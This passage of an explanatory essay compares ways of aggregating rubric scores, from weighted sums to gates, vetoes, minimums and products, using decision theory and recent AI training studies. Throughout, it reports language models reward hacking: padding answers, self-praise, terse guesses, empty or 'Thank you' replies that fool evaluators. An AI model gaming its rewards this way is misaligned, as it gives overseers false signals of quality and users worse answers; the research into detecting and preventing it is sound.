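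In the experiment, partial credit within groups and a single overall score each did as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers do not claim that an all-must-hold rule is better. None of the successful versions scored any criterion separately and added it to the total. A version with a single group matched the full method on appropriateness but had lower coverage, probably because all the answers to a question earned the same reward in about two thirds of cases, which left the model nothing to learn from in those cases.

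The word-for-word comparison also changes slightly more than the aggregation rule. The evaluator reads a group of criteria with an instruction that all must hold and returns one verdict for the group, instead of marking 30 criteria for a program to combine. It may read more strictly or more carelessly when it judges eight requirements together, which could account for part of the 8.9 points. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) avoids this problem by applying each rule it compares to the same criterion marks.

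The researchers also tried adding a criterion to every rubric that checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. When scores were still summed, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping had. Adding the same criterion to the full method raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers leave it out of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria. That is a fair reason when judging the method, but the result suggests that the missing criterion contributed about as much to the loss as summing the scores did.

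AI models scored all of these outcomes. On answers that physicians had also marked, the main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was wider for criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). A second evaluator, from the same family as the model that supplied the training reward, measured the loss of appropriateness under the sum at 8 points instead of 28. A third, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores overall but mostly the same order: 33.7 for the untrained model, 22.4 for word-for-word grouping, 20.3 for the full method and 14.4 for the sum. Under all three evaluators, the sum did harm and grouping recovered part of the loss, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the evaluator.

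### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other fields, using 200 questions per field and four general criteria. The criteria cover whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids redundant material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Field | Change from the untrained model, weighted sum | Change, full method |
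|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Changing only the aggregation rule worked about as well as the full method in dialogue, but not in science. There, grouping the criteria in their original wording, or scoring the list as a whole, recovered at most 3.2 points, while the full method with its rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, so naming an item does not satisfy them, and adding such a mention left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The model could still gain 10.8 points by adding correct but unrequested material.

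It isn't clear that the science answers got worse, because the two evaluators disagreed. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90 percent of the pairs it decided. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the evaluators gave different weight to completeness. That completeness also explains why the full method trails the sum slightly on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the research literature.

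The writing results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Unrequested material earned 18.9 points, slightly more than in dialogue, yet training on the sum improved the answers. The researchers do not know why. Developers can therefore use an audit of what earns points as a warning, but they can't use it to predict whether a model will get worse.

### Lenient evaluators and one-sided rubrics

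Four months earlier, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar reversal and attributed it to two other causes. Every run used a weighted sum, but the evaluator varied. The weaker evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical marks and 76 percent of science marks. The stronger evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 percent of marks in both fields.

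Every 25 steps, the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit were checked against the judgments of a three-member panel. Under the weak evaluator, the weighted share that all three members rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong evaluator, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak evaluator peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong one kept nearly all of its gain. Scores were summed the same way throughout, so a better evaluator alone reduces reward hacking.

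Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In the most common type, 33 percent of the total, the criterion required two things and the evaluator gave credit for only one. This is a problem for grouping, because an all-must-hold group is a compound requirement with many parts. If the evaluator overlooks a missing part, the model can still trade one criterion in the group for another.

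The same weakness probably contributed to the results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Of all the physician criteria checked, 27.5 percent were passed by the evaluator from the training family but rejected by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training on the sum, the figure was about 45 percent. The model had apparently learned to write answers that satisfied one family of evaluators in particular, which is a failure of judging as well as of aggregation.

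Mahmoud and colleagues propose the rubric itself as a second cause. Even when the medical model had been trained with the strong evaluator, the panel preferred it to the original on 85.8 percent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, rose by 1.1 points for completeness but fell by 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Over training, the share of presence criteria met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

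Mahmoud and colleagues describe this second finding as a correlation. They ran each configuration once and did not retrain with a more balanced rubric. Their design also cannot separate the effect of a one-sided rubric from that of the weighted sum, because every run used both. With these weights, an answer that contains everything on the list and commits every listed fault still scores about 90 percent. The rubric did list some of the faults that appeared. After training, answers met only 39 percent of the factual correctness criteria by weight, yet the total score rose. These failures were recorded, but other criteria outweighed them, as with the missing security in the website order. A stricter aggregation rule could have penalized them more heavily.

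### Biases planted on purpose

Evaluators differ in many ways at once, so comparing a weak one with a strong one does not show which particular fault a model exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting the fault themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one evaluator scores the answer against the rubric, and a second looks for a single irrelevant feature and returns b = 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The model trains on

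clean score + αb,

where α is usually 0.5. The features were certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Because the researchers track the clean score separately, they can see when the reward and the quality of the work part ways.

The researchers tested each of the four features on medical questions and on an instruction-following task. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did not appear for friendly phrases in the instruction task or for layout in medicine, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features there and so had little chance to learn that they were rewarded. The model sooner exploited features that tended to occur in good answers anyway. Training on the clean score raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. To check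 the clean evaluator, two of the researchers scored a sample of answers themselves, and their scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1.

This design gives the clearest evidence that a bias in judging can cause reward hacking by itself, since only the bonus changed. It offers no evidence about aggregation rules, because Wang and colleagues never varied them. The bonus is added to the clean score, so an answer with a clean score of 0.5 that praises itself earns 1.0, as much as a flawless answer that does not. The experiment could be adapted to test whether the model would have learned to praise itself under a rule that didn't let the bonus make up for a lower clean score.

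### Other changes to the arithmetic

Changing only the aggregation rule changes what a model learns. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, kept the evaluator and the rubrics fixed and changed only how each criterion's score entered the average. Their raw scores measure how confident the evaluator is that a criterion is met, so one very confident mark can outweigh several ordinary ones. An untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. Training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with very high and very low scores capped at limits recalculated for each group of answers. All three rewards are still averages, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, move further from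 adding points by estimating an answer's overall quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures. They report gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points over standard training on the harder criteria in medicine and science.

Changing the aggregation rule seems to matter less in ordinary evaluation. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and marks fixed, tried different weights and a hierarchical way of combining the marks, and found no consistent improvement. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. The difference is probably because no model was being trained against the score. Among answers written without regard to the rubric, those that get the main decision right often do well on the smaller points too, so most reasonable rules rank them similarly. The rankings differ when training makes rare answers common, as in the earlier example of a system whose worst output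 had the highest total.

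## Can better weights repair a weighted sum?

In the medical experiment, training on a sum with new weights left the model's answers about as poor as before. But that was only one of the infinitely many other sets of weights a client could choose. Weighted sums also have advantages. They rank any two deliverables, even when each is better at something. They give partial credit, so a provider who fixes one of three faults gets a higher total. They also put the trade-offs in writing, so anyone who reads the website order can see that security counts twice as much as style and can object before signing.

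### When adding scores is justified

The standard condition for a sum to represent somebody's values correctly is additive independence, from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Panchal's *Module 07 Multi-attribute Utility Theory* presents it as a test with two gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides how the website turns out. In one gamble, heads gives a site with both working payment and good security, and tails gives neither. In the other, heads gives payment without security, and tails gives security without payment. Each feature has a 50 percent chance in both gambles. A sum correctly represents the client's values if and only if the client is indifferent between two gambles of this kind at every level of the two criteria.

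Most clients would surely prefer the first gamble, because a payment page that leaks card numbers is worth little, and so is a secure shop that can't take money. Payment and security are then complements, and the client's utility needs an extra term:

u = k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + k₁₂s₁s₂.

If a site with both payment and security is worth 100 to the client, one with only payment 20 and one with only security 10, then k₁₂ is the remaining 70. Weights of 20 and 10 would give the complete site a score of 30, and weights that add up to 100 would score at least one of the incomplete sites too high. For substitutes, such as a telephone helpline and a live chat, k₁₂ is negative, because a client who has one gains less from the other. A weighted sum is correct only where k₁₂ is zero, which might be roughly true of style and page content.

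*Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* notes that most of the rating procedures it discusses assume independence, often implicitly. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that, however many criteria there are, two judgements about trade-offs are enough to tell whether a multiplicative model, which allows for interactions between criteria, reduces to a sum.

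A weaker condition is enough for a client who only wants to rank finished websites, with no gambles involved. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* describes this condition, which is that the trade-offs among any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. Some sum then gives the right order, although the client may have to transform the scores before adding them. De Neufville, in *Evaluating and Choosing Preferred Projects*, points out that X₁²X₂ ranks options in the same order as 2 log X₁ + log X₂, so a client whose values multiply can still add logarithms. This stops working when a score can be zero, because zero has no logarithm. A client who considers an insecure site worthless, however good the rest of it, has this problem, since a zero for security makes the whole product zero.

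### Steering effort with weights

A weighted sum that doesn't match the client's values might still get the provider to do the right work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model an agent who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, some of which the evaluator wants and some of which are gaming. The evaluator sees only measured features, such as a test mark, and each action raises one or more of them, possibly with diminishing returns. A scoring rule is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score and the agent can always raise the score by raising some feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a monotone rule makes a particular division of effort optimal for the agent, then some weighted sum does too.

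In their example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Dishonesty raises either mark faster than studying does. But if the teacher adds the two marks with equal weights, studying earns 4 points an hour and cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies. Neither cheating nor copying beats studying as long as neither weight is more than twice the other. At 75 percent for the test and 25 percent for homework, cheating earns 2.25 weighted points an hour and studying earns 2, so the student cheats.

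If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, the student can earn the same marks as an hour of studying by spending 24 minutes on each, with 12 minutes to spare. Because dishonesty earns the same marks in less time, no monotone rule, however strict, can make studying the best choice, and the client's only remedy is better measurement.

This is the best argument for repairing the weights instead of abandoning the sum, but its assumptions do not hold in a dispute over a website.

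A choice can be optimal in the theorem even if others tie with it. Suppose a provider has 10 hours for two tasks, and each hour adds one point to that task's score. If the client counts only the lower score, the provider's single best choice is 5 hours on each. With equal weights, every split earns 10 points, so the even split is optimal, but so is spending all 10 hours on one task. Diminishing returns would break the tie. Under pass-or-fail criteria, returns have the opposite shape, since half-done work earns nothing.

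The agent in the theorem also spends its whole budget, whereas a web agency would like to spend less. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that an agent with a cost for each hour behaves like one with some fixed budget. But that budget may be too small. In the website order, the provider acts as if it had 24 hours, while the client needs 36.

A yes-or-no verdict also breaks the requirement that the agent can always raise the score, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave such verdicts as an open question. Sensible pass-or-fail rules that no weights can reproduce are easy to find. Suppose a client wants a site to accept cards or bank transfers, and to offer help by chat or by telephone. A site with cards and chat should pass, and so should one with transfers and telephone. A site with cards and transfers but no help should fail, and so should one with chat and telephone but no way to pay. The two good sites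 have the same combined weight as the two bad ones, so if both good sites reach the pass mark, at least one bad site does too. The client can avoid this by replacing the list with two criteria, "takes payment" and "offers help", but must then require both.

The theorem also covers only one agent or several identical ones. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) describes a class with two types of student. An hour of studying adds 4 points to both marks for everyone. One type can instead gain 9 points an hour by cheating on the homework, and the other can gain 9 by cheating on the test. If the weights add up to 1, studying earns 4 weighted points an hour. One weight must be at least a half, so cheating earns at least 4.5 for one type of student, and no weights make both types study. Grading by the lower of the two marks makes both types study, because cheating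 never raises a student's lower mark. Alon and colleagues extend the example to any number of types and find cases where a nonlinear rule works for all of them but no weighted sum works for more than one.

This problem matters for a public buyer who issues the same rubric to every bidder, but a client who writes one for a single familiar agency can ignore it. Even with a single provider, the right weights depend on how many hours each kind of work takes, and the provider usually knows that better than the client. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) finds that when the verdict is accept or reject, even a linear rule's effect on an agent may depend greatly on where the agent starts. For instance, an agency that already has an accessible template would skip different work from one that starts with an empty page.

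### Allowing for manipulation in the weights

Another approach is to expect some manipulation and choose the weights accordingly. Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) models a score such as a credit rating. A borrower can spread spending over several cards, which improves one feature of the credit record without making default any less likely. Distorting each feature takes effort, and borrowers distort a feature more if it has a higher weight. Because some borrowers are better at this than others, the lender cannot tell a reliable borrower from a skilled manipulator. If all borrowers were equally good at it, the lender could subtract the expected distortion and lose nothing.

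In general, the most accurate linear score gives some features less weight than a statistician would after seeing the distorted data. It gives others more weight to keep the score right on average. The features that lose the most weight are those that people differ widely in their ability to manipulate and those that would be the most informative if nobody manipulated them. Cutting the weight of such a feature discourages people from distorting it, which makes it more accurate.

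Working through one of Ball's examples shows that reweighting can remove about 30 percent of the prediction error that manipulation adds. Two features each equal the borrower's quality plus an independent error, and quality and both errors have a variance of 1. Borrowers' ability to distort has a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second. Without manipulation, the best weights are a third each, and the mean squared error of the prediction is 0.333. If borrowers manipulate and the weights stay the same, the error rises to 0.395, even after a correction for average distortion. The best weights are then about 0.35 and 0.27, which lower the error to 0.377.

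*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a larger benefit from a field experiment in Kenya. The researchers gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, and offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. They had first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and text messages easier than calls. The researchers then adjusted the weights to account for these differences. When participants learned the details of the rule, the predictions of standard methods became 23 percent less accurate on average, against about 8 percent for the adjusted rule. A client who has to disclose the rubric therefore gains something by shifting weight towards what is hard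 to fake.

In both studies the evaluator wants an accurate prediction about a person whose quality the score does not change. A website's provider decides how good the site will be, so the client also cares about what the weights encourage. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat that problem for AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers compete on. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, with a benchmark designer as the principal and an AI developer as the agent. For a single test item, the best weight is

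v = xw / (x + rs),

where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the developer can improve on it, s is the noise in its score, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. An item with w = 20 and x = 1 deserves a weight of 16 if rs is 0.25, but only 10 if rs is 1. With several items, the weights are (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where M records how improving one item improves the others and Σ records the noise.

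Without noise, the formula sets the weights equal to society's values, even when some items are far easier to improve than others. Easy points do no harm in this model because an item's value grows in proportion to its score and each further improvement takes the developer more effort. This is a fair defence of a weighted sum when the client can trade one quality for another.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients for OLMES, a public collection of test questions, measuring value by workers' wishes about AI. They acknowledge that this measure leaves out consumers, safety and much else. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the most efficient way to improve performance on half of the items. Reinforcement learning was most efficient for a third, and pretraining, the long initial phase of training on general text, for 14 percent. Equal weights would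 therefore steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can improve.

The formula suits contracts that pay per point. It could backfire in a contract with a pass mark, because it lowers the weight of anything hard to measure reliably. If security audits are noisy, the formula might cut security from 20 points to 16, and the provider could then skip security and still score above the pass mark.

### What a pass mark always leaves expendable

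Write each weight as a share of the total, so that m weights add up to 1, and let t be the pass mark on the same scale. If a total of exactly t passes, the client must accept a deliverable that fails only requirement i whenever wᵢ ≤ 1 − t. The smallest of m weights is at most 1/m. So whenever 1/m ≤ 1 − t, which is the same as

m ≥ 1/(1 − t),

the provider can fail at least one requirement and still be paid, whatever the weights are. At a pass mark of 80 percent the limit is five requirements, exactly the number in the website order. A rubric with 30 criteria, like those in the medical experiment, would need a pass mark above 96.7 percent to make every criterion necessary.

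The client in the website order might notice that the provider can skip security and still pass, and raise security's weight from 20 to 25 by taking the points from style. The provider then has to include security, but accessibility still has only 20 points, so the provider skips that instead and delivers in 26 hours. The table gives the fastest way to pass under this and other sets of weights, with the hours for each requirement unchanged.

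| Weights for payment, accessibility, content, security and style | Pass mark | What the provider skips | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20, 25, 20, 10 | 80 | Security | 24 |
| 25, 20, 25, 25, 5 | 80 | Accessibility | 26 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | Security | 24 |
| 21, 21, 21, 21, 16 | 80 | Style | 34 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 81 | Nothing | 36 |

Weights of 21, 21, 21, 21 and 16 repair the contract if the client can accept a site without good style. A site that fails any of the other four requirements scores at most 79 points, so every accepted site meets all four. This works for any number of essential requirements if the extras together weigh less than any one essential and the pass mark equals the essentials' combined weight. With ten essentials at 9.1 points each and 9 points of extras, the pass mark would be 91.

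But a sum built this way accepts exactly the deliverables that pass every essential requirement, and the extras never affect the verdict. The weights also no longer show importance. Style gets 16 points and security 21, although the client would refuse a site over security and never over style. If somebody later changes the weights to show how much more security matters, say to 20, 20, 20, 30 and 10, a site could fail on payment, accessibility or content and still be accepted. If the client's real rule is that four things must work, it is safer to write that in the contract.

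### Weights that nobody agrees on

All of this assumes that the client knows the right weights. A client is often an organisation, and de Neufville warns that people with different interests can seldom agree on one set of values. The marketing department may want 30 points for style and the legal department 30 for accessibility.

Sometimes the choice of weights makes little difference to the ranking. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) tests how faithfully AI coding agents build video games from a written design. It gives equal weight to source code inspection, replay of recorded play and live playtesting. The paper also compares nine agents under every possible weighting. This only requires checking the extremes where one kind of evidence gets all the weight, because the gap between two agents' totals changes in a straight line as the weights change. The top three agents kept their order under every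 weighting, as did 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. When each kind of evidence kept at least half of its usual weight, 34 pairs kept their order.

A client and a provider could do the same before arguing about weights, by working out the verdict under each side's preferred weights. But they should expect less stability than this if the provider has tailored the work to the rubric. The 24-hour website passes with no margin, so moving one point of weight from style to security lowers its total to 79 and reverses the verdict.

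For a client with no idea of the right weights, *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes choosing the option that does best under the least favourable ones. The measure is an option's weighted total divided by the highest total that any available option could reach with the same weights. The worst value of this ratio, over all possible weights, turns out to be

min over i of fᵢ(x)/fᵢ*,

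where fᵢ(x) is the option's score on criterion i and fᵢ* is the best available score on that criterion. For example, a site that reaches 95 percent of the best available speed and 60 percent of the best accessibility is guaranteed only 60 percent. A site that reaches 80 percent on both is guaranteed 80 percent, whatever weights somebody later prefers.

Complete uncertainty about the weights thus leads to judging a site by its weakest criterion rather than by a sum. If every criterion is pass or fail and a flawless site is possible, any site that fails one criterion gets a guarantee of zero. Few clients are that uncertain. A client who is sure that style deserves at most 10 percent of the weight can exclude weightings that give it more, and the paper extends its method to such limits.

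### Units and ranges

Even when everyone agrees on a weight, its effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If an evaluator starts scoring speed out of 100 instead of 10 without changing its weight, speed counts ten times as much. The ratio in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* avoids this problem because multiplying all the scores on one criterion by ten doesn't change the ratio.

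A criterion's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose security has a weight of 20 and style a weight of 10, both scored from 0 to 1. If every bidder scores between 0.7 and 0.8 on security but the style scores run from 0 to 1, security can separate two bidders by at most 2 points, while style can separate them by 10. Style will then usually decide who wins, even though security has twice the weight.

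A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the worst bid gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result then depends on which other bids are entered. Suppose security is worth 60 points and style 40. Site A has raw scores of 80 for security and 60 for style, and site B has 70 and 90. With only these two bids, A gets all the security points and B all the style points, so A wins by 60 to 40. Now a third site enters with 20 for security and 50 for style, worse than both on each criterion. This widens both scales, so B now gets 50 points for security and A gets 10 for style, and B wins by 90 to 70. A bidder who understood the method could arrange for a weak third bid to change the result. The client can prevent this by fixing both ends of every scale before seeing any bids.

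Pass-or-fail criteria have no units to manipulate, but the parties can change the effective weights by splitting a criterion. If every item on a list counts equally and the provider persuades the client to replace "visual style" with separate items for fonts, colours and images, style's weight relative to security triples.

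## How do hard thresholds stop compensation, and how strict should they be?

A weighted sum scores each requirement separately, so a deliverable earns 20 points for security whether or not its payment page works. A conjunctive rule gives credit for security only if the deliverable also meets every other requirement, which changes which improvements are worth a provider's time.

Suppose the provider can't be certain of passing, and pᵢ is the probability that the deliverable passes criterion i. If the criteria pass or fail independently of one another, the probability of acceptance is

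P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Raising pᵢ, the probability of passing criterion i, raises P, the probability of acceptance, by that increase times the product of all the other probabilities. With five criteria and the other four at 0.9, that product is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If one of those four is at 0.1 instead, the product is about 0.07. Raising the probability of passing on style by ten percentage points then raises the probability of acceptance by 0.7 points instead of 6.6, so an agency that fails security nine times in ten has little reason to improve style.

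Raising one criterion's probability pᵢ increases the product P of all the probabilities by the size of the improvement times P/pᵢ, so the same improvement raises P most on the weakest criterion. If security is at 0.1 and the other criteria are at 0.9, a point of improvement in security raises P nine times as much as a point in style. Improving security is therefore still the better use of effort if it takes eight times as much effort per point.

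*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the same formula for grouped criteria, except that the gain is also multiplied by the group's share of the total weight. The product includes only the other criteria in the same group, which is why grouping the medical criteria limited compensation without ending it.

The formula assumes that the criteria are independent, but a careless agency tends to fail several at once. It also gives weak providers no reason to improve on just one criterion. If all five probabilities are 0.1, the product of the other four is 0.0001, so improving on any one barely raises the chance of passing all five and isn't worth the effort.

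### One website under seven rules

If every criterion is pass or fail, taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores gives the same result as a conjunctive rule, which gives 1 if every criterion passes and 0 otherwise. The rules differ when scores have more levels. Suppose the evaluator scores each requirement of the website order from 0 to 1, and the client considers anything below 0.6 a failure. An insecure site scores 1.0 on payment, content and style, 0.8 on accessibility and 0.3 on security. A plain site scores 0.8 on payment, accessibility and content, 0.7 on security and 0.2 on style.

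| Rule | Insecure site | Plain site |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, out of 100 | 82 | 72 |
| Every score must reach 0.6 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimum (the lowest score) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product of the scores | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Veto on security, then the weighted sum | 0 | 72 |
| Gate on everything except style, then the weighted sum | 0 | 72 |

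The minimum, the product and the geometric mean all rank the insecure site first, as the sum does. They penalize a low score for appearance as readily as a low score for security. Only the last two rules, the veto and the gate, separate essential requirements from the rest. A *veto* cancels all credit if the deliverable fails any of a few selected criteria. With a *gate*, the evaluator adds up the scores only if the deliverable reaches the minimum on every essential criterion. A site that failed on accessibility instead of security would pass this veto but not the gate.

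The rules also differ in how much compensation they allow. The minimum allows none, but it also gives no credit for quality above the lowest score. The insecure site's payment page could deteriorate from 1.0 to 0.3 without changing the result, the kind of sacrifice Armstrong objected to in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. The product allows proportional compensation, so halving one score cancels the benefit of doubling another. The geometric mean ranks sites in the same order as the product, but it can look deceptively lenient against a pass mark. If the insecure site scored 0.01 for security, its geometric mean would still be 0.38. Only a score of zero would bring the mean to zero, so a client who can't accept 0.01 needs an explicit minimum.

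Vetoes can also apply to comparisons between options. The French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing the ELECTRE family of decision methods in the 1960s. In these methods, if one option is worse than another on any criterion by more than a set amount, it can't be judged at least as good overall, however well it does on the other criteria.

A strict threshold on one criterion can still have little effect on the overall verdict. RAND, an American research organisation, gives an example in the manual for a tool that compares investment options. Each option has six measurements in two groups of three. A measurement below 2 misses its threshold and scores zero, one of 7 or more gets full marks, and one in between gets partial credit. Option A reaches every threshold, while B and C each miss one.

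| How far a missed threshold spreads | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| That measurement scores zero | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Its whole group scores zero | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The whole option scores zero | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

C wins under the mildest method because it gets full marks on four of its six measurements. A wins under the other two. All three rows use the same thresholds. In the last row, A also loses credit for its better measurements, because the overall score is the lowest of the six scores.

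### Gates and vetoes as training rewards

AI developers have adopted most of these rules. *CARE* (2026) multiplies a model's ordinary rubric score by the pass-or-fail marks on a set of criteria written to catch reward hacking:

reward = rubric score × s₁ × … × sₖ.

Under a hard threshold, one failure makes the reward zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images faithfully, similarly cancels credit for the final answer and the other criteria when the evaluator confirms a listed pitfall. Deducting points would be weaker because a model could earn them back by adding material.

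A gate can allow some shortfall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise the answer receives its weighted sum, even if one essential criterion is only half met. Across 15 benchmarks, the method beat training on automatically checked final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average. The method also changed the criteria and how the evaluator checked them, so the gate may account for little of the improvement.

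Developers have to choose carefully where to place a gate. In one example from OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for software that computes training rewards, a program must compile before it earns anything. Passing tests then earns up to 0.7 and tidy style up to 0.3, so a program that compiles but fails every test can still earn 0.3 for style. Another example adds a second gate that requires at least half the tests to pass.

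In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence that a gate can prevent compensation. They trained models on a main reward, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and a side reward, such as brevity. Models trained on the sum of the two learned to give short guesses. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one answered "1" with no working (the correct answer is 4). Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

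One method counts the side reward only if the model earns the main one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1 percent of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0 percent for one trained on the sum of the two rewards. Its answers were also 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone, so the gate kept much of the benefit of rewarding brevity.

The theory behind this result shows why a gate can be better than demanding everything at once. Suppose a guess is always short and is correct 10 percent of the time. A worked solution is correct 91 percent of the time, and 10 percent of the time it is both correct and short. The rest are never short. If correctness and brevity each earn one point, these are the average rewards:

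| Rule | Guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Add both rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Count brevity only if the answer is correct | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| Pay one point only if the answer is both correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Li and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of training, that the model ends up guessing under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning only one of them, provided the side reward is easier to earn. The theorem doesn't cover an all-must-pass rule, which gives no credit for a single success, but in this example such a rule still gives the model no reason to prefer a worked solution to a guess. The gate does give it a reason, because a correct answer earns credit even when it is long.

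Someone still has to choose the main reward. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model's behaviour least, reasoning that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. With this method, they chose correctness in every setting they tested. A client can usually make the choice without an experiment.

### The worst step and the product

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares using the sum of scores with using the minimum score when training models to solve mathematics problems. An AI evaluator scored each step of a solution. In the usual method, a step's credit includes the sum of the scores of later steps, so a model can gain credit by writing more steps that score well. Preparatory remarks scored well and attempts at solving the problem often did not, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Cheng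 and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the current and later steps.

Training on the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3. But at step 270, this model also began to game the evaluator, giving empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The evaluator scored these answers highly because it judged each step of an answer without information that no more steps would follow.

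A minimum over the steps of a solution can't penalise a step that the model never writes. This loophole should be smaller in a rubric with a fixed list of criteria, since an empty answer fails most of them. Cheng and colleagues reduced the loophole by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average score to 53.3. Training with a sum instead of a minimum still collapsed at training step 25 with this extra reward, so the aggregation rule mattered as well as the extra checking.

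*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A fully helpful but seriously unsafe answer earns 1 × 0 = 0, and so does a perfectly safe but unhelpful refusal. An equal-weighted average would give both 0.5. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, so training rewards the model for offering whatever help is safe. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, which reduce the reward without cancelling it.

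In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained one model this way and another to refuse unsafe requests. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the first model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the second. They found the first more helpful in 53 percent of answer pairs and the second in 30 percent. The result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them, because neither model was trained on their sum.

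When the main reward is pass-or-fail, multiplying by it is the same as gating on it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared the two methods using a main reward that could take intermediate values. Multiplication shortened answers without lowering their quality scores. Gates at several different thresholds produced lower scores and answers that were too short, which the paper attributes to instability from the sudden cut-off. Li and colleagues had success with gates on correctness, which is naturally yes-or-no, but a quality score has no natural cut-off.

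### Rewards too strict to learn from

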